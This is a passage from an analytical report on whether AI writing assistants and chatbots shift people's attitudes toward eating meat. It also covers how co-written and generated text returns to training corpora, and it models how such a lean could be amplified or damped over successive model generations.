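In the preprint *Changes in Attitudes Toward Meat Consumption*, Karakaş and Jaeger (2025) surveyed 101 people before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT-4o that they describe as open-ended. Afterwards, participants reported a weaker commitment to eating meat. They also believed less strongly that eating meat is necessary and natural, but their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken.

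Faunalytics' *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors* explains that most of the reasons people give for eating animals fall under four beliefs, which psychologists call the "4 Ns". These are that eating meat is "necessary" for health, "natural" (roughly, that humans evolved to do it), "normal" because most people do it, and "nice" because meat tastes good.

It makes sense that a conversation would weaken the first two beliefs more easily. A chatbot can describe healthy vegetarians or question whether we should eat as our ancestors did, but it can hardly persuade someone that few people eat meat or that bacon tastes bad. Still, a study with 101 participants has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.28 standard deviations of the individual changes, so it could easily have missed smaller shifts in the other two.

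If the pattern is real, it matters for the loop because the beliefs that moved, that meat is necessary and that it is natural, appear mostly in arguments about meat, such as the father's reply on the parenting forum. People write such arguments much less often than they write about meals. When they praise a steak in a restaurant review, they express the belief that meat is nice, and when they include chicken in a recipe without comment, they treat meat as normal.

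Karakaş and Jaeger call their experiment a proof of concept, and it had no control group. Answers could have changed because people had just been thinking about meat, or because they saw the same questions twice and guessed that the researchers hoped for a change. *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. The trial gave daily strategies to people who already wanted to eat less meat. They ate substantially less during the trial and a month later, but so did the group that received no strategies. Without that group, the researchers might have credited the strategies with the whole reduction.

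In a conversation about meat, a chatbot can answer objections, and the person knows that their views are the subject. In co-writing, the model proposes sentences in the writer's own voice, addressed to somebody else. Bhat and colleagues found that people who wrote this way felt in full control because they could, in principle, always edit the text. A conversation could change people's views more, because it contains more argument, or less, because they are on their guard. It also produces nothing that the person would publish, so even a perfect version of this experiment would not test the first step of the loop for meat.

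### Other studies of chatbots and moral views

UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study in which 33 people pretended to be considering a lifestyle change, such as going vegan, and chatted with either GPT-4 or a human persuader. Participants found GPT-4 more persuasive, particularly about veganism and graduate school. It wrote four times as many sentences as the human persuaders and offered practical help, such as the names of vegan brands. But people who were only pretending to consider veganism gave up nothing by being persuaded, so the study doesn't show whether real views on meat move as easily as other opinions.

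*Wild Narratives* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in which 240 people talked with chatbots designed to speak from an animal's perspective. The eight groups differed in how many animal-like features their chatbot had. Because every group talked with a chatbot, the comparison can show which features matter, but not whether the conversation changed attitudes more than no conversation would.

The better-controlled studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern subjects other than meat and animals. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and one that argued from whatever produces the best overall outcome. The 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the chatbots, and judged them alone again two weeks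 after that. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their reliance on rules and 0.98 in their reliance on outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

These are large effects for moral views, and they lasted longer than any shown for co-writing. However, participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas would have been a better test.

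Their second experiment, with 274 people, included a group that had no chatbot. Participants also gave their views on 11 proposed policies, on subjects such as abortion and compulsory vaccination, that the chatbots had not been programmed to discuss. People who had talked with the rule-based chatbot relied more on rules than the group without one, and this reliance was in turn associated with less support for nearly all of these policies. None of the policies concerned animals, but if a conversation about general principles can affect opinions on subjects that nobody mentioned, an assistant might influence views on animals while helping with something else.

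### Reasons to expect smaller or larger shifts

Most people can hold an opinion about fracking without having to do much about it. Someone who eats meat most days and concludes that it is wrong has to change what they eat or live with the conflict, which gives them a reason to reject arguments against eating meat. They have also eaten it for years and like the taste.

For some people, eating meat is also part of a political identity. In *Why the right resists veg(etari)anism*, Ioannidou, Harlow and colleagues (2025) link right-wing resistance to vegetarianism with an ideological commitment to eating animal products. A few well-phrased suggestions from a writing assistant are unlikely to change that commitment.

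Faunalytics' *Don't Tell Me What To Do!* describes an unsuccessful attempt to make 1,070 British meat-eaters more willing to change. It explains that people who feel pressured may hold on to their habits more firmly, even when the message fits their own values, a defensive response psychologists call reactance. Autocomplete may provoke less reactance because a suggestion doesn't tell anyone what to do, although some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed did want to push back.

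*Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues, 2025) had one language model try to persuade another, which played an invented person, to eat less meat. When that person was an older, conservative man from the countryside, his stated intention to eat less meat fell during the first rounds, which looks like reactance, and rose after about the third. The result deserves little weight because no people took part and the correlation between attitude and intention in the simulated answers was suspiciously high, at 0.96.

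Strong prior views don't rule out a shift, since the 2026 co-writing experiments included the death penalty, on which many people have firm opinions. Which side the suggestions take may matter more for meat than it did in those experiments. A suggestion that defends eating meat may relieve a meat-eater's unease, whereas one that criticises it implies that they do something wrong several times a week. But most people already find eating meat acceptable, so suggestions in its favour can change fewer people's minds.

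Opinions on narrower questions could be much easier to influence. Suppose a local council asks for comments on a proposed trout farm, and a resident who has eaten fish all his life starts to write about traffic. His writing assistant suggests adding that the farm should stun the fish before killing them. He has never thought about this, so he has no position to defend. If Bem was right that people infer weak attitudes from their own behaviour, he may form an opinion by writing the sentence. The same would apply if the assistant had suggested that fish feel no pain.

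Some evidence suggests that people change their views on subjects they have rarely considered. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, people talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about free trade or a legal market in kidneys, a subject on which few of them probably had settled views. All four styles of argument shifted attitudes, and most of the changes lasted at least a week.

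But people may be persuadable for reasons other than ignorance about farming. Faunalytics' *Reducing Prejudice Can Lead To Dietary Changes* describes a video against speciesism that had a small effect on speciesist attitudes and led people to eat less meat and dairy over the following week. Feelings of injustice and taking the animals' perspective seemed to drive the changes in behaviour. Awareness of how farms routinely treat animals had no significant effect. An assistant that only supplied facts might therefore change people's views less than the trout example suggests.

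Co-writing would most likely shift general attitudes to eating meat by less than the 0.2 found for social media, and attitudes to unfamiliar practices by at least that much. Both guesses could be wrong, since none of these studies involved an assistant that finishes people's sentences.

### Attitudes, diets and text

There is far more research on persuading people to eat less meat, and its results look discouraging. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomised studies, with about 87,000 participants, that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, so the average person in a treatment group ate less meat and other animal products than about 53% of the control group, compared with 50% if the interventions had no effect.

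| Type of intervention | Average reduction in consumption (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All interventions | 0.07 |
| Appeals to the environment | 0.09 |
| Appeals to health | 0.08 |
| Appeals to animal welfare | 0.03 |
| Changes to menus and similar choices (three estimates) | 0.21 |
| Attempts to reduce only red and processed meat (separate analysis) | 0.25 |

Even the 0.07 may be too high, because journals tend to publish positive results. Correcting for this lowered it to 0.01. The figure for red and processed meat doesn't show whether people ate more chicken or fish instead.

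Earlier reviews were more optimistic, partly because they counted outcomes other than what people ate. Of the ten largest effects in one previous meta-analysis, nine were changes in attitudes or intentions, and the tenth came from a study without random assignment. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments in which a 20-minute documentary produced very large changes in what people intended to eat but did not change what they ate.

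AI may be better at changing behaviour on other subjects. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that it can change political behaviour. But a person can take a political action once, whereas eating less meat means choosing differently at meal after meal.

Failure to change diets matters less for the feedback loop than it would to an animal charity, because a training corpus contains what people write about food, not what they eat. If a woman watches a documentary, announces on a forum that she is giving up chicken, and then keeps eating it, a crawler may copy the announcement but won't record her meals. Researchers worry that participants in meat trials say what sounds good, which is a serious problem for measuring diets but makes no difference to a corpus.

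Diet affects text indirectly, because people write about their meals. If people's attitudes towards animals change but their diets don't, most of their recipes and restaurant reviews won't change either. A change of attitude would therefore appear mainly in the arguments people write about animals and meat, and only faintly in their other writing about food. Assistants could still alter that other writing directly, through the ingredients and words they suggest by default, without changing anyone's mind.

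### The missing experiment

An experiment on co-writing about meat would need four randomly assigned groups: one writing with an assistant that leans towards eating meat, one with an assistant that leans against it, one with a neutral assistant, and one with no assistant. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect suggestions have just by interrupting people and narrowing the range of topics. Comparing each biased assistant with the neutral one would isolate the effect of its bias.

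Designing the neutral assistant is the hard part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic, but an autocomplete has to suggest text on the topic the person is writing about. Splitting the suggestions evenly for and against eating meat would not be neutral either if most people defend eating it. The best option is probably to have people write alone in a pilot study and then match the suggestions to the mix of opinions and topics in their texts. Such an assistant would have no lean relative to what people write unaided, which is the comparison that matters when assisted text returns to training data.

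The researchers would ask about attitudes two weeks before the writing task, among unrelated questions, combining two precautions from the 2026 experiments. Mathur and colleagues also advise keeping participants unaware of a study's purpose. The survey should cover the 4 Ns and at least one unfamiliar practice, such as stunning fish. Participants would answer it again right after writing and a month later.

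At one month, participants would write two short texts without an assistant: a reply to a forum question about farming and a description of a meal they like. They would do this before the last survey, so that its questions don't remind them of the subject. No published co-writing experiment seems to have included this step, although unaided posts account for most of the uncertainty in the earlier example of a person who publishes a hundred posts a year. Judges who don't know which group a text came from would record the opinion it expresses and whether it mentions animals, so that the results include changes of subject as well as changes of opinion.

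The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a comparison between two equal groups, the number in each is then approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The top line is about 15.7. If d is 0.2, its square is 0.04, and each group needs about 390 people. For an effect of 0.5, the size of the change in the social media posts, 63 would be enough. A fairly cheap study could therefore establish whether assistants change what people write about meat, while finding out whether they change minds would take a much larger one.

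Some participants will also drop out. Lyu and colleagues lost 21% of theirs over three weeks, and at that rate the researchers would have to recruit about 500 people per group, or 2,000 in all. If attitudes to meat move only half as far as attitudes to social media did, each group would need about 1,570 people at the end, more than took part in the whole 2023 experiment. Adjusting for each person's answers in the first survey would reduce these numbers. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, each group would need about half as many people, or 200 for an effect of 0.2 and 800 for an effect of 0.1.

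## How assisted text returns to training corpora

Assisted text could influence later models even if writing with an assistant never changed anyone's mind about meat. For this to happen, developers would have to collect the text and their models would have to learn something from it, which is the fifth step of the loop. *Olmo 3* (2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of how developers choose training data. It documents a model that the Allen Institute for AI released together with its data. Other developers may do some of this differently, but anyone who trains a model on the web faces much the same problems.

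### From a forum page to a training set

The father's assistant finished his sentence on the parenting forum so that it called meat a necessary part of a growing child's diet. A later model can learn from his reply only if a crawler copies the page. About three quarters of Olmo 3's main training text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly scans the public web and publishes the results. Common Crawl would miss the reply if the forum required a login. It might also miss the reply if the page loaded its comments with a script, because it doesn't open pages in a browser and gets little text from such pages, as He and Govindan (2026) point out in *DeGenTWeb*.

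Software then strips out the page's code and formatting, leaving the father's reply as a few lines among other people's. Nothing in those lines marks which words came from the assistant. Next, simple rules delete pages from blocked sites, pages in other languages, and pages that are very short, very repetitive or full of symbols or spam phrases. These rules removed most of the documents Olmo 3's developers started with. But none of the rules concerns opinions, and a fluent reply in ordinary sentences would usually pass. He and Govindan sampled recent pages and found that about 85% of those with a reasonable amount of English text passed similar rules from an earlier corpus.

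| Stage of preparing Olmo 3's web text | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Pages from 104 Common Crawl scans | 252.6 |
| After simple rules | 38.8 |
| After deleting exact copies | 12.8 |
| After deleting near-identical copies | 9.8 |
| After deleting repeated passages | 9.7 |
| In the final training mix | 3.2 |

Deduplication accounts for the next three rows. When several documents are nearly identical, the software keeps the one that Common Crawl copied most recently. If a food blogger has an assistant tidy up an old recipe, and the two versions are similar enough, the corpus will keep the assisted one. The last step deletes repeated passages only if they are at least 500 bytes long, or roughly 80 English words. The autocomplete in the 2026 experiment suggested about 24 words at a time, so even word-for-word copies of a suggestion that many people accepted would normally stay in the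 corpus.

Assisted text may gain an advantage at the next stage, when a classifier scores each document for quality. The classifier learned by comparing ordinary web pages with examples of good text, which included explanations that people had written on Reddit and several collections of chatbot conversations. The method extends an older classifier that other developers have used. *Gaperon* (2025), which documents a French and English model, describes the older classifier as trained to pick out synthetic instructions and popular Reddit explanations from general web text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the older classifier's examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4.

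A post that reads like a chatbot's answer would therefore tend to score higher than a clumsier post with the same opinion. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that quality classifiers of this kind fail to distinguish generated from genuine text and sometimes score the generated text higher.

However, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined text from tools for sabotaging crawlers, and nobody appears to have run the same test on posts that people wrote with an assistant. A single phrase accepted from the assistant may make little difference to a post's score.

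Olmo 3's developers used this score to decide how often each document appears in the training data. In one example they give, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents on a topic are left out, while the top 5% appear seven times. If an assistant's edits raised a page's score from just below the cut-off to just above it, the page would enter the corpus. If the page was already above the cut-off, better prose could make it appear more times, along with any opinion the assistant had added.

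Developers also decide how much text to include on each topic. Wettig and colleagues divide the web into 24 topics, and text about animals falls under several of them. Recipes and restaurants are in food and dining, nutrition and veterinary science are in health, farming is in industry, pets are in home and hobbies, and activism is in politics. Developers choose the shares by training many small models on different mixes and estimating which mix would do best on standard tests. For Olmo 3, this greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. When Wettig and colleagues chose a mix for a test of academic knowledge, the shares of science, history and health went up. Their mix for a test of everyday common sense had more text about home and hobbies and more how-to guides, the format that includes recipes.

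These choices could change how much of a model's text about chickens describes them as ingredients rather than as pets or patients, even though none of the choices concerns the ethics of eating meat. The effect may be larger than that of assisted writing.

### How much AI text the crawlers find

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how much AI text is on the web. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl scans made between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran one detection program on all the pages and a second on those with English text.

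Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that contains AI text. To measure false alarms, the researchers looked at scans from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text. The main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those scans and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. To measure misses, they used texts of known origin, and Open Pangram caught about 72% of the fully AI-generated English ones.

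If a detector flags a share F of all pages, catches a share C of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share W of the others, the true share of AI pages is

(F − W) / (C − W)

If a detector flagged 25% of English-only pages, the figures for those pages would imply a true share of about 30% (0.205 / 0.675). The researchers used a more complex statistical model that combines both detectors and lets their error rates vary by type of page.

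By one estimate, about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It also varies widely across the web.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most linked sites | 11.6% |
| On the least linked sites | 27.5% |
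| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu and .gov addresses | about 6% |

The less linked sites belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. The paper's examples include a pizza restaurant and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Charities, universities and government departments more often have addresses ending in .org, .edu or .gov. If pages about food and animals follow the general pattern, AI probably helps write a larger share of menus, recipes and farm shops' pages than of campaigners' reports or veterinary research. Most of the AI text about animals would then be everyday writing, in which assistants seem likely to favour convention.

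### New pages and old pages

Other measurements appear to contradict the 24%. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in only 10% of a sample of English pages from July 2026, but in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has generated most of the text in about half of new English articles since early 2025.

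AI text is more common among new pages than among all pages because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. If 36% of new pages contain AI text, and new pages make up 28% of the total, the share for all pages is 10%. The estimate for new pages is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center, where Bestvater and colleagues work.

Bestvater and colleagues classed 10% of pages as AI text, while the October study estimated 32.8% for English-only pages. Both teams used Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues probably set it more strictly. It flagged about 1% of their .com pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the October study. A stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but misses more pages that AI has only edited, so assisted text could make up much of the gap. The age of the pages can't explain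 the gap, because both figures cover old and new pages from the same archive, a month apart. Bestvater and colleagues also did not correct for missed text, but this would explain only part of the gap, since a detector that catches 72% of AI pages would reduce a true share of 33% to about 24%.

The trends are also hard to reconcile. AI's share of all pages rose faster over time, but its rise should have slowed as it approached half if AI's share of new pages had stayed at about that level, as Graphite's figures suggest. AI text may be spreading on pages that aren't articles, which Graphite did not count, or people may be using AI to revise pages they published years ago.

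The figure that matters for the loop depends on how much old text a developer keeps. Common Crawl published 36 scans between the release of ChatGPT and August 2026, so at least 68 of the 104 scans behind Olmo 3 are older than ChatGPT. The newest of the 104 date from the end of 2024, when about 11% of pages contained AI text, judging by the growth rates in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. A corpus like this dilutes assisted text heavily, but one that relied on recent pages would dilute it much less. The amount of dilution affects how a lean changes over repeated rounds of training.

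### What the counts leave out

Much of the AI text on the web is machine-written, rather than written by a person with a model's help. He and Govindan estimate that at least 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 consist mostly of machine-written text. They designed their method to exclude sites where a person wrote the text and a model polished it.

These sites still matter to the loop because someone who asks a model for thirty blog posts about family dinners and publishes them unread passes on all of the model's defaults. The pass-through is then close to 1, compared with a third to a half in the co-writing experiments. Fully generated pages could therefore carry more of a model's lean into a corpus than co-written ones do, and this effect doesn't depend on anyone being persuaded.

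Detectors miss much of the lightest assistance. The October study tested its detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had written with current models. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and the second detector 34%, but these texts were heavily assisted, with models producing 77% of the words in the median text. In the 2023 experiment, writers took an average of 31% of their text from suggestions, and the father on the parenting forum accepted only seven words. A detector that scores his whole page would almost certainly miss those words. It also can't find a suggested idea that a writer has put into their own words.

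Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much AI text concerns animals or meat, or a count of AI use on farming or animal advocacy sites. The few counts of AI recipes range from a few per cent of recipes on established recipe sites to about a third of those for medical diets on Pinterest. These counts don't show whether the AI recipes contain more meat than the others.

### Conversations and ratings

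Text can also reach a later model without appearing on a web page, because chatbot conversations can become training data. Conversations can also affect a later model indirectly. In one documented example, Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained partly on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Those users' questions and ChatGPT's answers therefore influenced which web pages a different developer's model learned from.

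A developer can also train a model directly on conversations and on users' ratings of its answers. Suppose the man with the food blog asks a chatbot for a pasta bake, gets a recipe with chicken, enjoys it and clicks thumbs-up. He is rating a dinner, but a model trained on his rating may become more likely to suggest chicken as well as that sauce. A vegetarian might rate the same recipe badly, but as long as most users eat meat, the average rating will tend to favour the default of including meat.

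Post-training on users' conversations can return assisted text to a model even if the assistant changes no one's attitude and no one publishes the text. Each example could also influence the model more than an example from the web would, because post-training datasets are tiny compared with a web corpus. How much a company relies on these conversations depends on its policies and on which ones users let it keep.

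### What survives post-training

Post-training could in principle undo whatever a corpus taught a model about meat. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily post-training instils and removes opinions. They took American survey questions that the majorities of two groups answered differently, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then built 11 sets of training examples, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

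They trained three small models on these sets with combinations of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), it produces several answers to a question, and the training reinforces those that earn above-average rewards.

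All the combinations exaggerated the balance of opinion in the examples. When 70% of the examples came from one group, the model sided with that group more than 70% of the time on the questions it had trained on. The exaggeration also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to every option, so it did not result only from always choosing the most likely answer. It would therefore add to the exaggeration caused by how software picks words. Having the models reason before answering largely prevented the exaggeration, but an autocomplete that has to respond within a second or two has little time to reason.

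A model's existing preference for one party was easy to remove with supervised fine-tuning but hard to remove with DPO or GRPO. A further round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of answers brought the model back to the middle, however partisan it had been. With DPO, an even mix left the model close to where it started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle. Some models trained with GRPO did not return to the middle with any mix.

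A developer who noticed a model's bias about meat and wrote suitable examples could therefore probably correct it. But the models' opinions moved less on questions that the examples did not cover. Developers have obvious reasons to write examples about party politics, and perhaps some reason to write them about whether eating meat is wrong. They have little reason to write examples about how often a model suggests chicken for a quick dinner, or whether it refers to a hen as "who" or "that". A model's explicit opinion on meat is thus easiest to override, while its default suggestions and wording are more likely to keep reflecting the corpus.

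An important limit of the experiment is that Liu, Xu and colleagues instilled the opinions through post-training rather than a web corpus. An attitude learned from millions of pages may be harder or easier to remove. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's small model lost its extra concern for animals during unrelated training, so some attitudes can disappear even when nobody is trying to remove them. But that concern had been added recently and went against much of what people write. The habit of putting meat in dinner has support throughout the corpus and may well be more durable.

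Post-training can also introduce a lean, because developers often train one model on another's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues had models with strong political or religious preferences answer sets of 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, academic knowledge or arithmetic. Smaller models trained on those answers shifted towards the original models' preferences, although answering the questions didn't require any opinions. Nobody has tested whether attitudes towards animals spread in the same way. If they do, a lean could pass to a later model through answers to arithmetic problems, and removing assisted text about meat from the corpus would not stop it.

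## When the loop would amplify an attitude and when it would dampen it

Suppose a company changes its post-training and, by accident, its new model suggests meat for dinner a little more often than people would choose it themselves. If the company corrects the mistake in its next model, later models will still learn from the extra meat recipes already on the web. But each generation passes on only a fraction of the shift it received, so the shift fades. If the company never notices the mistake, post-training creates the same shift in every new model, adding to what the model learns from the recipes. The shift then settles at a somewhat larger size than post-training alone would produce. It would grow without limit only if each model passed on at least as much of the shift as it had received.

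A feedback loop can increase a bias with every new model and still leave it only slightly larger than it began. Most warnings about these loops, however, describe a bias that keeps growing. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), for example, argues that biases compound, making each new model more distorted than the last. It cites studies in which models exaggerated the biases in their training data, and hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly.

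### A simple model of the loop

The model below is an illustration with rough numbers. It follows the size of the lean, L, from one model to the next.

Suppose that a share s of the training corpus is assisted text, and that writers let through a fraction a of the lean (the pass-through). Assisted text then differs from unaided text by a × L, and the corpus as a whole by s × a × L. The next model might copy this difference exactly, shrink it or exaggerate it. The factor g describes this, with 1 meaning an exact copy. Post-training then adds an amount b, the same in every generation. So

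next L = g × s × a × L + b

The product g × s × a is the carry-over, the fraction of a lean that returns in the next model. If it is below 1, the lean changes less each time and settles at

b / (1 − g × s × a)

The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that *a* is about 0.35. The obvious figure for *s* is 24%, the share of web pages that contained AI text in August 2026.

With a at 0.35 and g at 1, the carry-over is 0.084. If post-training adds 0.5 each time, successive models have leans of 0.500, 0.542 and 0.546, after which the lean barely changes, for a total rise of 9%. When people publish a model's text exactly as generated, a is 1 and the total rise is 32%. The 24% includes both assisted text and text published as generated, so on these assumptions the true rise lies between 9% and 32%. If post-training adds 0.5 only once, with a at 0.35, the next two models have leans of 0.042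 and 0.004.

The table shows how much larger a persistent lean becomes when AI text makes up more of the corpus or the next model exaggerates what it learns.

| Share of corpus (s) | Co-written (a = 0.35), copied exactly (g = 1) | Co-written, exaggerated (g = 1.5) | Published as generated (a = 1), copied exactly | Published as generated, exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 9% | 14% | 32% | 56% |
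| 50% | 21% | 36% | 100% | 300% |
| 90% | 46% | 90% | 900% | no limit |

The 24% figure is too high for a corpus like Olmo 3's, which has so much text from before ChatGPT, and it may be too low for menus or recipes. The lean would grow without limit only under conditions very different from today's. With s at 0.24 and a at 0.35, a model would have to exaggerate the lean in its corpus about twelvefold for the carry-over to pass 1. At exactly 1, the lean would increase by b in every generation.

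The sixth step of the argument, that each round adds at least as much to a lean as it loses, is therefore necessary only for growth without limit. Post-training keeps replacing what is lost, so a standing lean can become 9% larger even though the loop loses more than nine tenths of it each round. If writers mostly pushed back against suggestions, a would be negative and the loop would make the standing lean slightly smaller.

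Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a similar result for retraining in general. In his basic model, each new prediction is α times a stable signal plus β times the current prediction. Retraining settles at α / (1 − β) times the signal if β is between −1 and 1, and has no stable point if β is exactly 1. In one example, the signal is the quality of a video, and the platform's own predictions affect how long people watch it. Hardt shows that suitable adjustments to training can recover the direction of the signal even when the model's influence is much stronger. That is useful if the signal is quality, but in the simple model above, b corresponds to the signal, so the loop settles on whatever the developers keep adding, whether or not anyone would want it.

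### If people's own views move

So far, people who write alone have kept the same views throughout. Suppose instead that each generation of assistants shifts their average position by c × L. By the time the next model appears, people have moved part of the way towards the old one, so the lean between them becomes

next L = (g × s × a − c) × L + b

In the 2023 experiment, attitudes moved a little less than half as far as the text did, which suggests that attitudes change by about 0.15 times the lean immediately after writing. If we guess that half of all people write with assistants and that a quarter of the change lasts until the next model, c is about 0.02.

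With b still at 0.5, the lean now settles at about 0.53. But people move towards the model by about 0.011 each generation, and the model shifts by the same amount, staying ahead of them, because it learns from their text and then gets the same push again. After 50 generations, people's average position has moved by about half a point, even though the carry-over was always well below 1. Someone who compared each new model with current public opinion would find the same lean every time and might conclude that nothing was changing.

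The drift continues only because these equations have no term that returns people towards their original attitudes. If people lost a fifth of the accumulated shift in each generation, the shift would level off at about 0.055. The drift would also stop if developers trained every model towards one fixed position, because people could approach that position but not pass it.

Taste, family habits and the price of food probably pull attitudes to eating meat back fairly strongly after an assistant shifts them. They have less influence on views about whether farms should stun fish before killing them, so a steady drift in those views is more plausible, although people seldom write about the subject.

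The simple model leaves out the spread of opinions among readers, which Tsirtsis and colleagues studied with an assistant that never changes, and any tipping point, like the trust threshold of Qiu and colleagues. It sets no upper limit on the lean, though a model can't put meat in more than 100% of dinners. It also assumes that *a* doesn't depend on the size of the lean and that developers collect the corpus afresh each time. Because it follows only an average, it can't show whether unusual views are disappearing.

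### How long an old attitude stays in a corpus

Old text matters most when public opinion changes. Suppose people turn against factory farming, and everything they then write without an assistant reflects their new view. If developers trained each model only on new text, and 24% of that text repeated the previous model's attitude, the old attitude's weight would fall to 24% after one round, 6% after two and about 1% after three.

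Developers usually keep the text they have collected. Hardt also analyses this case, assuming that each model reproduces its corpus exactly. An old attitude then fades much more slowly, but it still fades as long as enough new human text is added. The table applies his formula to a corpus that starts with a block of old text and gains a block of the same size each round.

| Rounds since opinion changed | Weight of the old attitude with no AI text | With 24% co-written text (a = 0.35) | With 24% published as generated (a = 1) |
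|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 20% | 28% |
| 10 | 9% | 12% | 18% |

After five rounds, most of what remains of the old attitude comes from the archive alone. After ten, AI text published as generated has roughly doubled its weight. A developer who wanted models to keep up with public opinion about farming could gain more by giving old pages less weight than by removing co-written pages.

### Whether the next model exaggerates its corpus

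All these figures assume that g is 1. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, examined when models preserve the balance of their training data. In their set-up, each round adds m examples from people and k from the current model to everything collected so far, and a new model learns from the whole collection. The human examples always come from the same distribution. If a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, they prove that it never differs from the bias in human data by more than

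(m + k) / m × δ

When 24 of every 100 new examples come from the model, the limit is 100 / 76 × δ, or 32% more than δ. The simple model also gives 32%, because in both cases the model's output enters the corpus unaltered.

The size of δ depends largely on how a model picks its answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women who work in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely label calls them all nurses, so the next dataset contains too many nurses. A model that samples labels at random in proportion to their probabilities calls two thirds of them nurses, which keeps the balance the same.

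The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, where 60% of people's quick dinners contain meat. Suppose 24% of each new corpus consists of the previous model's recipes and people's habits don't change. A model that samples in proportion suggests meat 60% of the time in every generation. If the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, the first model suggests meat 69% of the time. The next two models reach 73% and 75%, and the rate settles just below 76%.

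The lean grows from about 9 points to more than 15, an increase of about two thirds rather than 32%. Near 60%, each extra percentage point of recipes with meat in the corpus adds about 1.8 points to the share of suggestions with meat, so g is well above 1. People's own recipes still stabilize the corpus. If every recipe came from a model, the share of suggestions with meat would pass 99% in the fourth generation.

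Taori and Hashimoto also ran such loops with real models, which supplied up to 80% of the new examples. An image classifier learned from a collection of pictures, half of them showing dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8%. Such classifiers give each picture a single label, but their mistakes tend to follow the balance of the training data, so overall they behave rather like samplers.

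In another task, a model labelled photographs of people doing everyday things. For activities where about 70% of the people in the dataset were women, the first model gave the label "female" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds this rose to 97%. For activities where most people were men, the labels shifted towards men.

This is probably their most relevant result for speciesism. A model that exaggerates whichever view is more common in each context would write about pigs more consistently as food and dogs more consistently as family, which would widen the difference in treatment that Hagendorff and colleagues object to. Because these shifts go in opposite directions, an average taken over all animals might not change at all.

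In a text experiment, Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, complete sentences from the web. They compared sampling from the more likely words with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which was more than their formula had predicted.

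By contrast, the proportion of toxic continuations stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, both below the 23% of the original human text that was toxic. Searching for the most likely text can therefore weaken a style that only a minority uses. The same may happen to angry descriptions of slaughterhouses, though nobody has tested this.

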